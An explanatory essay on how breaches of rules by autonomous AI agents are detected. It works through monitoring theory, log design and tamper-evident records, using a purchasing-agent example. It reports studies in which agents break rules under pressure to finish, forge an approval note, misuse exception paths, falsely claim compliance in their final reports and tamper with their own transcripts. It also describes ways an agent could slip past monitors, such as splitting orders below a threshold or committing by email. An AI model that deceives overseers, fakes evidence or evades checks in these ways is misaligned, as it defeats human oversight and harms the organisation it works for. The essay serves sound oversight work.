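# How Breaches of Obligations by AI Agents Are Detected

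## What a breach is and who can notice it

An AI agent that works on its own for an organisation must follow laws, contracts, company policies and its user's instructions. Failing to follow any of these is a breach, and breach detection means finding out when one has happened. A breach often produces no error message. The order still goes out or the file still opens, and the work continues until somebody notices. The agent itself, other agents, a separate monitoring service or human auditors can notice the breach.

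The term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find that even leading companies stress different things. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model's control over its own steps and tools. The standard ISO/IEC 22989, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) adopt in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, defines an agent more broadly as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. The properties in *The AI Agent Index* (2025) are more useful for detection. An agent can reach a goal without being told precisely how, its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation, and it acts as if it were pursuing an objective. Ghanem and Al-Bander add long-term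 planning and treat all of these properties as matters of degree. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval step in between ranks high on all of them.

Take a purchasing agent of roughly that kind at a manufacturing company. It watches stock levels, writes to suppliers and places orders, under three rules:

- (a) it must get a manager's approval before committing more than 10,000 euros;
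- (b) it must notify the supplier within 48 hours of learning of a delay;
- (c) it must never open personnel files.

### Obligation, prohibition, breach

An obligation is something an agent must do, keep true or refrain from. A prohibition, such as rule (c), is an obligation to refrain. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) defines a violation as not performing a required action or performing a forbidden one. Anything no rule covers is permitted. In that paper, each rule also has a condition that determines when it applies. Rule (a) does not apply to an order for 9,000 euros, so such an order cannot breach it. A breach, or violation, is therefore an act or omission that fails to meet an obligation in force at that moment.

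An agent can breach an obligation with or without intending to. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) distinguishes inadvertent violations, which bring the agent no advantage, from strategic ones, which benefit the agent and which it chooses to attempt.

An agent can also breach a rule without having the facts it needs to recognise the breach. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a test case in which a user asks an agent to send an onboarding folder to a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a headcount plan restricted to HR and management, but nothing in the tool's output shows the restriction. Five frontier models each committed violations in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases with similarly hidden facts.

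*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did have the facts, placing 12 open models in simulated workplaces where the agent could not finish its task without breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document and the software kept prompting the agent to finish, the models broke it in 43.6% of runs on average, with a range from 1.0% to 89.7%. In 98.3% of these violations, the text of the rule had already appeared in a tool result. An agent that has read the rule could report its own breach, though whether it will is an open question. If the agent lacks the facts, it has nothing to report, so somebody with access to the company's other records has to find the breach.

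### Detection is only the check

*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from enforcement, which consists of checking for violations and reacting to them. In its organ transplant example, one norm forbids using racial data to allocate organs, another requires an inspecting authority to make random checks every two months, and a third imposes a fine on the hospital if such data are found. The inspector's task is detection, which is useful even without a fine. For example, a company that learns of an unapproved order may simply cancel it.

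Whether a breach occurred is also a separate question from who is to blame for it. The survey *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018) lists blame among the problems that follow detection, because the agent that violates a norm may not be the guilty party. Suppose the purchasing agent commits 14,000 euros because of an approval that another agent invented. This breaches rule (a), which requires a manager's approval, but determining whose fault it was takes a different inquiry.

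### Why blocking everything in advance fails

Preventing a breach is better than detecting one, and prevention sometimes works. If the company never gives the purchasing agent access to the personnel archive, the agent has little opportunity to break rule (c). A more general safeguard is the reference monitor, which *VIGIL* (2026) describes as a trusted component that no action can bypass and that aborts any action that violates a policy. In the simulations of *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a shield of this type cut violations from 77% to zero, and 80.5% of the refused episodes still ended in a compliant delivery.

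According to the same paper, that result depends on correct obligations, a check on every consequential action, and trustworthy evidence that the preconditions hold. The purchasing agent could defeat each of these conditions. It could agree a purchase by email, outside the ordering system. It could split an order for 14,000 euros into two of 7,000, both under the limit. Agents typically violate such obligations through the combined effect of steps that are each compliant, according to the paper. Or the agent could supply the missing evidence itself. Lee and colleagues saw Muse Glimmer 30B add a false note that the chief financial officer had approved a regulatory return by email, and the regulator's simulated portal accepted the return.

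Rule (b) is hard to enforce by blocking for a simpler reason, which is that the agent breaches it by failing to act. When the 48 hours run out, there is no tool call to stop. Software can identify which required actions are still missing and prompt for them, as the engine in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) does for in-car assistants, but it can't do this for rule (b) if it receives no information about the delay.

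Blocking violations in advance can also slow everything down. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service whose deliverers wait while each addressee opens the parcel. Nobody would receive damaged goods, but the post would be slow and tiresome for everyone. Having people approve every step an agent takes causes the same problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it impossible as chains of actions grow longer. Some rules also need exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Companies build emergency options into their systems for such cases, and the agent can then use them too. In 52 of 178 sampled violations from *Unfinished-Bench*, the normal path was closed and the agent took the exception path without meeting its conditions, which made this the most common route to a violation.

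### Four channels for one breach

Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered pumps for 14,000 euros without approval. The agent itself could notice the missing approval when it rereads its record of the day, and write to the manager about it. A peer agent, such as the one that matches invoices in the accounts department, could receive the supplier's invoice, find no matching approval and report the purchasing agent. A monitoring service could compare every order above 10,000 euros with the list of approvals and raise an alert. A human auditor could sample forty orders from the quarter, ask to see the approval for each and find that one is missing.

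Most of this scheme is old. Grossi and colleagues name random checks, constant monitoring "like a referee", and denunciation by other agents, which the institution must then verify. They do not list an agent's own admission. They assume that the referee works perfectly, because the system's designer would have programmed it, though they concede in a footnote that later developments might make this assumption obsolete. Language models now do some of the refereeing, and nobody can program them to be right, so each channel needs its own error figures.

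### Measuring a channel

In one quarter, the purchasing agent makes 200 purchases above 10,000 euros, 20 of them without approval. The monitoring service flags 24 purchases, 15 of which lack approval. The service reads only the ordering system, but the agent agreed 30 of the 200 purchases by email.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Share of real breaches that the channel fails to flag | 5 of 20, or 25% |
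| False-alarm rate | Share of compliant cases that it wrongly flags | 9 of 180, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are real breaches | 15 of 24, or 62.5% |
| Detection delay | Time from the breach to the moment when someone able to act on it knows of it | Order on Monday at 9:00, alert at 9:05, manager reads it on Wednesday at 9:00: 48 hours |
| Coverage | Share of the relevant conduct that the channel observes at all | 170 of 200, or 85% |

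A miss rate can include breaches that never appear in the data being monitored. If four of the five missed breaches were email purchases, the service overlooked only one of the 16 breaches in its data, about 6%. A vendor who tests on the ordering system's logs will therefore measure a miss rate of 6%, although the company's actual rate is 25%. Better rules will hardly help, because most of the missed breaches are not in the data. Criado and Such give an example in which three robots move between six offices, a rule forbids entering an occupied office, and cameras watch only some of the corridors. Two robots break the rule in unwatched corridors, and the monitor detects no violation from what it directly observes.

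Tamper-proof records do not solve the problem, because a record can be genuine and signed but cover only part of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification provider that had to exclude 82 public web addresses because its readings might have been partial. For 74 of them, the reading had stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit.

A channel's precision depends partly on how common breaches are. If only 4 of the 200 purchases had lacked approval, the same service with the same miss and false-alarm rates would have flagged 3 real breaches and about 10 innocent purchases, lowering its precision to about 23%. *VIGIL* reports 95.8% recall (a miss rate of 4.2%) and 89.6% precision in an evaluation on 152 labelled runs and 216 executions of real-world skill bundles (packaged abilities for agents). In a company where violations are rarer than in that test set, a larger share of the alerts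 would be false.

Delay is the easiest measure to make look better than it is, because people can stop measuring when the alert is sent, even if nobody who could cancel the pumps has read the alert. Miss rate, false-alarm rate and precision all depend on knowing the right answer for each case, and labels can be wrong. Wu and Gong changed 32 of the original labels when they reviewed their 600 traces by hand.

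### Where the questions come from

Long before language models could place orders, researchers on normative multi-agent systems studied how autonomous programs, often with different owners, could work together under shared rules, which they call norms. In their survey of this literature, Dastani and colleagues ask what monitoring is and why it is done, what is monitored, who monitors, and how. By norm monitoring they mean checking whether an agent follows the norms, which is needed because agents are autonomous. A monitor may examine actions, states of the world or an agent's internal deliberation. It may sit inside or outside the agent, and it may be one central observer or several that share what they see, with a full or partial view. Dastani and colleagues also note that most architectures in the field treat the monitor as an abstract facility and seldom implement one.

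Part of the difficulty was that somebody had to translate every policy by hand into a formal notation. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers wrote norms as conditional rules, as constraints in temporal logic or in special languages for describing actions. An agent built on a language model can use the policy as written. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents receive norms as ordinary text together with an action for reporting one another, and a language model judges whether an agent's recent actions amount to a clear violation. This avoids the translation, but the verdict then depends on how the model interprets the text. Another weakness of plain language is that models' compliance depends on where the rule appears. Under the same pressure to finish, the models in *Unfinished-Bench* broke a rule in 8.5%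 of runs when the user stated it directly and in 43.6% when it appeared in a document.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. This departs from another assumption of earlier theory, that an institution cannot look inside the agents it regulates. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It wrote that the exception path was for re-sending payments the bank had returned, but then used that path. Anyone reading the reasoning could have foreseen the breach, whereas the final report described the payment as following the documentation. How long such text will stay informative is uncertain, and *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the signal fragile.

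Finally, people can ask these agents what they or their teammates did and get an answer in words, but the answers vary widely by model. After violations that Lee and colleagues sampled, Gemma 4 26B claimed compliance in 12 of 20 final reports and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which paired agents with a cheating teammate, the two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 86.7% to 96.7% of their reports and the other models in 0% to 20%. A company that replaces the model behind its purchasing agent may therefore start or stop hearing about breaches even if its rules stay the same.

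## Writing obligations so that a breach can be recognised

Under rule (a), the purchasing agent needs a manager's approval before it commits more than 10,000 euros. The rule leaves open whether an email reading "we'll take them" commits the company, and whether two orders for 7,000 euros on the same afternoon count as one purchase. If the company doesn't settle these questions in advance, the agent, the monitoring service and the auditor may each answer them differently, and nobody can compare their findings. To settle them, the company has to turn the rule into a test that somebody can run on a trace, the time-ordered record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and their results.

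### From a sentence to a test

Most formal work on norms defines them using the same few parts. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) defines a norm as a condition, an act or state that the norm requires or forbids, and a deadline. The norm takes effect when the condition becomes true and stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, even if the condition stops holding in the meantime. An agent breaches an obligation if the deadline arrives before the required act or state, and a prohibition if the forbidden act or state occurs before the deadline. The deadline can be any event, such as a manager's approval. The test takes little computation, because a program reads the trace once and has to remember only whether the norm is currently in force.

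Exceptions complete the test. The table applies these parts to the three rules, with exceptions that the company might plausibly allow.

| | Rule (a): approval | Rule (b): notice of delay | Rule (c): personnel files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent starts a purchase above 10,000 euros | A message about a delay enters the trace | None: in force from the first day |
| Act | Forbidden: committing the company | Required: notifying the supplier | Forbidden: opening a personnel file |
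| Deadline | A manager's approval of that purchase | 48 hours after the trigger | None |
| Exception | Production has stopped and no manager answers within two hours | The supplier reported the delay itself | None |
| Pending | Until approval or commitment | Until notice or the end of the 48 hours | As long as the agent has opened no file |
| Fulfilled | On approval, if the agent has not yet committed | On notice within the 48 hours | Only when the company retires the agent |
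| Breached | On commitment without approval | When the 48 hours end without notice | On opening a file |

Rule (a) works better as a prohibition on committing the company before approval arrives than as an obligation to obtain approval, because an agent that never makes a large purchase doesn't need approval. The wording also affects how early the test detects a breach. Alechina and colleagues describe a road where cars may drive at no more than 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. If the norm forbids driving faster at position 2, the test reports a speeding car there. If the norm instead obliges the car to pass position 2 at 60 mph, the test reports the same car only when it reaches position 3, where the obligation expires.

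The company still has to define the terms in the table. "Committing" should cover an order, a signature and an acceptance by email. To catch split orders, the test can add up everything the agent buys from one supplier for the same purpose within a week. The second order for 7,000 euros then takes the total to 14,000 and counts as the breach. The approval should come from the manager's own account, since the agent could otherwise write the note itself. For the emergency exception, the company should require evidence of the stoppage and of the unanswered request.

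The word "learning" in rule (b) is difficult because nobody can observe the moment when an agent learns something, so the test counts time from when the information reaches the agent. If the warehouse's email arrives on Monday at 10:00, the agent has until Wednesday at 10:00. The company has to decide whether the agent must send the notice by then or the supplier must receive it by then. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) allows for both readings. Under one, the agent complies by starting the required action before the deadline, and under the other it must also finish the action by then. A notice on Thursday may limit the damage, but the agent has already breached the rule.

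Each delay also needs its own copy of the obligation. Otherwise, a notice about Monday's delay could appear to settle a different delay reported on Tuesday. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, criticise an earlier logic that could not represent repeated duties such as paying rent, and they distinguish violations by when they occurred.

Rule (c) needs no deadline, because a single act breaches it, but the company must decide which acts count as opening a file. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) describes how software can reason about what an action implies. For example, playing an audio file implies using it, so a ban on use also covers playing. Similarly, copying a personnel file, or calling a search tool that returns its text, could count as opening it.

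Fornara and colleagues also distinguish exceptions by how they affect a norm. An ambulance that enters Milan's restricted traffic zone never incurs the duty to pay the charge. A schoolteacher may borrow a new DVD that Italian libraries cannot yet lend to others, although the prohibition remains in force for everyone else. A person in quarantine may leave the house if it catches fire, which is an event outside the rule. Similarly, the purchasing agent's duty to notify could lapse if the supplier went out of business on Tuesday. Fornara and colleagues write exceptions separately from the norm so that nobody has to alter a rule while agents are relying on it. Their software checks the exceptions first.

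### Achieving, keeping and refraining

Rule (b) requires the agent to achieve something by a deadline, and rules (a) and (c) require it to refrain from doing something. A company may also want its agent to keep something true throughout a period, such as having at least ten pumps in stock until the end of the year. Shams and colleagues give the example of an emergency agent that must halt water distribution for two time units after detecting poison.

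An agent fulfils an obligation to achieve with one timely act, and being idle before the deadline doesn't breach it. But the agent breaches its obligation to keep ten pumps in stock as soon as only nine remain, and reordering the next day doesn't undo that. Logically, keeping ten pumps is the same as never letting the stock fall below ten. However, the stock shrinks unless the agent keeps ordering, whereas the agent can satisfy rule (c) by doing nothing. A log can record the event of opening a file, but somebody has to measure the stock level, and a count every evening will miss a shortage that lasted from noon to three.

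### When a finite trace proves a breach

While an agent is still running, only the beginning of its trace is available to check. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science concerned with checking running systems against a specification, handles this by allowing a third verdict. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines the three verdicts: "false" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the requirement, "true" if every continuation would satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A 'beginning' that earns "false" is called a bad prefix, and one that earns "true" a good prefix. With only two verdicts, a monitor would have to call the purchasing agent compliant or in breach on Tuesday, when the agent still has a day left to notify the supplier.

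The verdict on an obligation to pay a supplier eventually can never become false. After 1,000 days without payment, the agent could still pay on day 1,001, so the trace is not a bad prefix. The same is true after any number of days, so the verdict stays unknown until the agent pays, when it becomes true. If the agent must pay within 30 days and has not paid by day 12, the verdict is still unknown. Once day 30 has passed without payment, the verdict is false because no continuation can satisfy the obligation. Fornara and colleagues conclude that an obligation without a deadline gives the agent no incentive to perform it.

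Rules that use "never" work the opposite way. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that a monitor can stop observing as soon as a bad state occurs, since nothing later can repair the violation. A monitor could therefore find a breach of rule (c) at any moment, but no finite record of good behaviour can prove that the agent will never open a personnel file.

For some requirements, monitoring can never establish either compliance or a breach. One example is a requirement that the agent eventually answer every question a supplier asks, for as long as it runs. An unanswered question may still get an answer, and the supplier may ask another question after all the earlier ones have been answered. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) calls a prefix "ugly" if no finite extension of it is good or bad, and calls a requirement with ugly prefixes non-monitorable.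 By this definition, "pay eventually" is monitorable, because a payment would show that the obligation was met. A vendor can thus truthfully describe an obligation as monitorable even though its software could never report a breach of it, so a company should ask which verdicts are possible.

A breach of an obligation with no deadline can be recognised once the trace ends. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) covers traces that eventually finish, and classifies an unfinished trace by whether some or all of its possible completions would comply. If the company retires the purchasing agent while an invoice is still unpaid, the trace ends and the agent has breached its obligation to pay eventually. A deadline is better than waiting for the trace to end, since the agent may run for years.

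The unknown verdict covers situations that call for different reactions. On Tuesday, if the agent has sent no notice and opened no file, rules (b) and (c) are both pending. If it does nothing more, it will breach rule (b) but not rule (c). In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart similarly split the unknown verdict into possible future violation and possible future conformity. A company could use this distinction to send a reminder before the 48 hours run out.

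A monitor that reports only a final verdict also cannot count breaches. Once the agent has opened one personnel file, the trace is a bad prefix for "never open a personnel file", and so is every continuation of it. The monitor will therefore show "false" from then on, however many more files the agent opens. To count breaches, it has to restart the test after each one.

### Omissions and comparisons

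A single log entry showing that the agent opened a personnel file proves a breach of rule (c), even if the rest of the log is missing. An omission, such as failing to notify a supplier, is harder to prove because no event marks it. Software that runs its tests only when a new entry arrives may therefore not run when the 48 hours expire. A clock has to generate an event at the deadline, which is how Fornara and colleagues treat deadlines.

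The record must also include every act of the kind the obligation concerns. If the log contains no notice to the supplier, the agent may have failed to send one, or it may have used a channel that the log doesn't cover. Fornara and colleagues met this problem with the Web Ontology Language, a standard for representing knowledge that treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so software using it cannot conclude from a missing record that a driver has not paid. They therefore added rules that treat a payment as not made if no record of it exists by the deadline. Such rules produce false alarms when payments are made but not recorded. Rule (a) has the same weakness, because an agent breaches it by making a commitment without approval, and an approval may have been given but not recorded.

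Other duties cannot be judged even from a perfect trace of one case. Suppose the company requires its agent to treat suppliers equally, and the agent cancels an order after a delivery arrives three days late. The trace may show that the contract allowed this, but whether the agent treated the supplier equally depends on what it did when other suppliers were three days late. Runtime verification normally classifies each execution by itself, as Bauer and colleagues note, so someone also has to collect and compare similar cases. The comparison may be inconclusive if no two cases were alike. The company could then give copies of the agent the same case with only the supplier's name changed.

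### What a monitor can and cannot tell

The tests so far assume a monitor that can observe everything they refer to. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) drops this assumption. It defines a norm as the set of runs that comply with it, and a monitor as a function that takes the actual run and returns all the runs consistent with what the monitor observed. The monitor detects a violation if every run in that set violates the norm, and compliance if every run complies. If the set contains both kinds of run, the monitor can't determine which occurred.

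A monitor is sound for a norm if every violation it detects is real (no false alarms), and complete if it detects every real violation (no misses). Bulling and colleagues call a monitor with both properties sufficient. These properties depend on the norm, so a monitor can be sufficient for rule (c) and useless for rule (b).

For rule (a), consider one possible purchase of pumps for 14,000 euros. The agent either orders them or doesn't, and a manager has either approved the purchase beforehand or hasn't, which makes four possible runs. Only an order without approval violates the norm. Suppose that this is the run that occurs. A monitor that reads only the ordering system detects the order, but the set it returns contains one run with approval and one without, so it can't determine whether the norm was violated. A monitor that reads only the list of approvals finds none for this purchase, but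 the agent may not have ordered anything. Combining the monitors keeps only the runs in both of their sets. That leaves the order without approval, so the combined monitor detects the violation.

Bulling and colleagues prove that monitors built from temporal-logic formulas are always sound, meaning they never report a violation that didn't happen. However little such a monitor observes, the set of possible runs it returns always includes the true one. Combining these monitors can therefore only reduce the number of missed violations. In an example about a narrow road, a car from the right has priority and two cars must never be on the narrow stretch together. Three simple monitors each miss some violations, but together they detect them all. The proof doesn't apply to monitors that can make observation errors, such as a noisy camera or a language model that misreads an email. Such a monitor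 may rule out the true run and report a violation by an agent that committed none, and adding more monitors of this kind could add false alarms.

A violation that the monitor cannot see directly may still leave evidence later. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats a verdict as something an observer can infer from a partial view, and compares systems in which a hidden error occurs. In one, everything visible looks the same with or without the error, so nobody can ever infer that it happened. In another, a visible sign always follows the error, but the delay has no upper limit. An unapproved purchase by email may resemble this second system if every supplier eventually sends an invoice. The company would be certain to find out, but perhaps not in time to cancel the pumps.

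*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) proposes extra verdicts for monitors with a limited view, including "unknown, but it will never be violated from the monitor's point of view". A monitor of rule (c) without access to the archive's log could return this verdict from the first day. A plain "unknown" would suggest that the monitor might still detect a breach.

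### Replacing a rule that the monitor cannot check

If a monitor is not sufficient for a rule, the company can add observations. That can be expensive or impossible, so Alechina and colleagues look for a replacement rule that the existing monitor can check perfectly. Every violation of the replacement must also violate the original rule, so that nobody is punished unfairly, and no other replacement that meets this condition may catch more violations.

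In the road example, the speed limit is 60 mph and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. A camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The nearest norm it can check forbids driving at 80, so cars at 70 break the limit undetected.

The same thing happens to rule (a) if the monitoring service receives purchase amounts only in bands: up to 5,000 euros, 5,000 to 20,000, and above 20,000. An unapproved purchase in the middle band may or may not exceed 10,000 euros. The closest rule that produces no false alarms forbids unapproved purchases above 20,000. Suppose that 20 purchases in a quarter break the original rule and 13 of them, including the pumps for 14,000 euros, fall in the middle band. The replacement rule catches only the other seven, a miss rate of 65%.

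The company could also err in the other direction and flag every unapproved purchase above 5,000 euros. This would catch all 20 breaches. But if the agent also made 180 purchases between 5,000 and 10,000 euros, which need no approval, the service would flag those too, and precision would fall to 10%. Alechina and colleagues exclude such replacements because they assume that a detected violation leads to a penalty. If an alert only leads someone to look up the exact price, a few false alarms may be acceptable, but probably not when nine in ten alerts are false.

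When a monitor can't establish all the facts about an obligation with a deadline, the method narrows the trigger, widens what counts as performance and postpones the deadline. Suppose the log records only dates, and the agent learned of a delay on Monday. It may have learned of it a minute before midnight, so a breach of rule (b) is certain only if Wednesday ends without a notice. The replacement rule therefore passes an agent that learned of the delay on Monday at 9:00 and wrote on Wednesday at 17:00, although it took 56 hours. Recording the hour would let the monitor detect this breach with almost no extra effort, and such fixes are worth looking for before weakening a rule.

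Alechina and colleagues require the replacement to work in every system that fits the known facts about the domain, not only the one the designer has observed. If all unapproved purchases so far went to one supplier, a check for that supplier's name would find all of them but would miss any later unapproved purchase from another supplier. The general problem is computationally hard, and their method can take time that grows exponentially with the number of observations and terms in the norms, but a person can work out the answer on paper for three rules and a handful of yes-or-no observations.

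They also argue that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. This gives a company that wants its agent to follow the original rule a reason not to tell it what the monitoring service checks. An agent that knows the service checks only purchases above 20,000 euros also knows that it can buy pumps for 14,000 without approval. The company can give the agent the 10,000-euro rule and keep the 20,000-euro test for the monitoring service. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* leaves the rule as it is and changes what is observed, proposing a monitor that chooses which observation resources to deploy when it can't deploy them all.

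### Vague standards

Many obligations don't name an observable act. For example, a company may tell its agent to act reasonably or to pay reasonable prices. Alechina and colleagues describe a university that requires lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. Software can hardly tell whether the feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the assessment.

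Sharpening a standard in this way could turn "pay reasonable prices" into "collect three quotes and accept none that is more than 10% above the lowest". The agent can apply this rule before it orders, the monitoring service can check it the same day, and two people who look at the same purchase will usually reach the same verdict. The test can also look for the quotes and the accepted price in the trace, whereas under the original wording people would first have to agree on what "reasonable" means.

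Making a standard more precise leads to wrong verdicts in both directions. When a broken pump has stopped production, paying 15% more for delivery the next morning is probably reasonable, yet it breaks the rule. Three inflated quotes satisfy the rule, and an agent under pressure to finish could collect them on purpose by asking two suppliers it knows to be expensive. The university's checks have the same weakness to different degrees. If proper feedback must include a grade, a missing grade proves a breach. Brevity is much weaker evidence, since two precise sentences may help a student more than a page of copied text. Anyone making a standard more precise should therefore separate conditions that every acceptable act must meet from signs that merely tend to go with good conduct, and treat only a failure to meet those conditions as a breach.

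The company can instead leave the standard vague and let a person or a language model judge each case. A judge can take the stopped production line into account, and the agent has no fixed threshold to stay just inside. But judging takes longer and costs more per case, and the agent knows less beforehand about what will count as a breach. Judges also disagree and make mistakes. Wu and Gong had to correct some of their labels, although they asked only whether an action broke a given policy, which is a narrower question than whether a price was reasonable.

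For most standards, it makes sense to use rules for the clear cases and judgement for the rest. The company could accept any price within 10% of the lowest quote and treat a price more than 50% above it as a breach if the agent recorded no reason. The test would return "unknown" for everything else, and a reviewer would decide, including whether to accept an excuse. If reviewers accept nearly every purchase up to 20% above the lowest quote, the company can raise the lower threshold. Reviewers should also check some purchases that passed automatically, because an overpriced pump would pass if all three of its quotes were inflated.

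## Keeping records that show what the agent did

To check rule (a), a program needs the amount of each purchase, the time of the commitment, and the time and subject of the approval. If the log has no field for approvals, the program cannot tell whether any large purchase complied. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a record omits a field needed for a rule that software can check mechanically, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it means that a company has to work out its log fields from its rules before the agent starts work, because nobody can add a missing field afterwards.

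### What to record

To prove later that the 14,000-euro pump order broke rule (a), the company would need roughly the following.

| Record | For the pump order | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's account, its model version and whoever gave it the task | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| Authority and rules in force | A limit of 10,000 euros, from version 7 of the purchasing policy | Whether the order needed approval on that day |
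| Inputs | The stock report and the supplier's quote, with arrival times | What information the agent had, and since when |
| Tool calls and results | The supplier, item and amount, and the order number that came back | What the agent ordered, and whether the order went through |
| Approvals | The manager's account, the exact purchase and the time | Whether approval came first and covered this order |
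| Outside effects | The supplier's confirmation, the delivery and the invoice | Whether the log matches what happened |

The record should also include the version of the rule that applied at the time, which is easy to forget. If the company lowers its approval limit to 5,000 euros in April, an auditor in June has to know that a March order for 8,000 euros needed no approval. Recording the declared version may not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for a record of the configuration in force at run time, because a software package can silently load a reduced set of rules under its usual name and version number.

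Logs need to include the arguments and results of each tool call. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so no one can reconstruct the action. For rule (c), such a log could show that the purchasing agent searched the company's files, but not that the search returned a personnel file.

Logs should also record failed attempts. For example, a log might show that an agent queried customer records and then sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second. An auditor couldn't tell from this log whether the agent worked normally or got around the check. Nian and colleagues find that current traces rarely show retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate steps. A missing step may not have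 happened or may not have been recorded, and they suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each step may be necessary to tell the difference.

They also try to estimate how far existing software is from meeting such requirements. Their scanner reported 617 security weaknesses in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. They treat security as a precondition for trustworthy records, but a security weakness doesn't mean that log fields are missing, and they examined no commercial systems. The count is therefore weak evidence of how complete any particular agent's logs are.

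### Who could have changed the record

An agent's own account of its work is the easiest record to obtain and the easiest to falsify. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) considers it insufficient for settling a dispute. The paper cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into the July 2026 break-in at the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI's agents. The investigators found agents researching ways to tamper with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

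Logs written by the agent's harness, the software around it, are better evidence if the agent has no write access to them. The provider who runs the agent usually does have write access. If the manufacturing company complains about the pumps, it may have to rely on evidence from the provider it is complaining about.

The systems that the agent acts on also keep logs. The supplier has the email in which the agent accepted its quote, and the personnel archive may list every account that opened a file. The agent's provider normally can't edit these logs, and they show effects that may be missing from the agent's own trace. But each log covers only one system and rarely shows why the agent acted or what it knew. A log also loses much of its value if the agent has administrator rights on that system.

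Software can also make later changes to a record detectable. It computes a hash of each entry, a short value that changes if anyone alters the data, and includes that hash in the next entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the entry after it. But whoever controls the entire log can recompute the hashes from that point onwards, so somebody outside has to hold a recent hash for comparison.

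Ghanem and Al-Bander turn these differences into four grades, defined by the strongest adversary the evidence withstands.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own narrative | The agent |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The operator, host or provider |
| 2 | Signed records whose hashes an outside witness holds | A provider that fabricates entries before sealing them |
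| 3 | Records from attested execution, where hardware certifies which code is running | Someone who compromises the hardware's own root of trust |

An audit's evidence takes the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the order is sealed but the list of approvals is an ordinary provider log, a finding about rule (a) rests on grade 1 evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a procurement agent whose operator later rewrites the list of exceptions. An internal audit team with a second agent cannot detect the change from the provider's logs, but witnessed hashes would expose it. This conclusion is based on the design of the systems, not on an experiment.

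Nian and colleagues rate integrity on a different scale, with four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale ranks the technique, so a hash-chained log reaches the third level even if it never leaves the provider. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's criteria, that log would still be grade 1, because the provider could rebuild the chain. A company that buys a "tamper-evident" log should therefore ask who holds the hashes and the signing key.

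### Unaltered but incomplete

None of these grades measures how much of the agent's conduct the record covers. The web readings that stopped at a size limit, described earlier, could have earned grade 3. The same verification provider also found that 298 pages had changed between two readings, 294 of them without any change in length. A check that compared only lengths would have missed those 294, even with perfectly sealed records.

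Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore attach a declaration of scope to every record that a conclusion depends on. It states whether the observation was completed, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the purchasing agent, it might read: "Export completed; all orders placed in the ordering system from January to March; purchases by email excluded because the system does not receive them." An auditor who reads this knows that finding no breach in the export doesn't rule one out in the emailed purchases. If a record has no declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed. The declaration is separate from the grade because a provider may seal an incomplete record or leave a complete one open to editing.

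### Why software needs approvals as data

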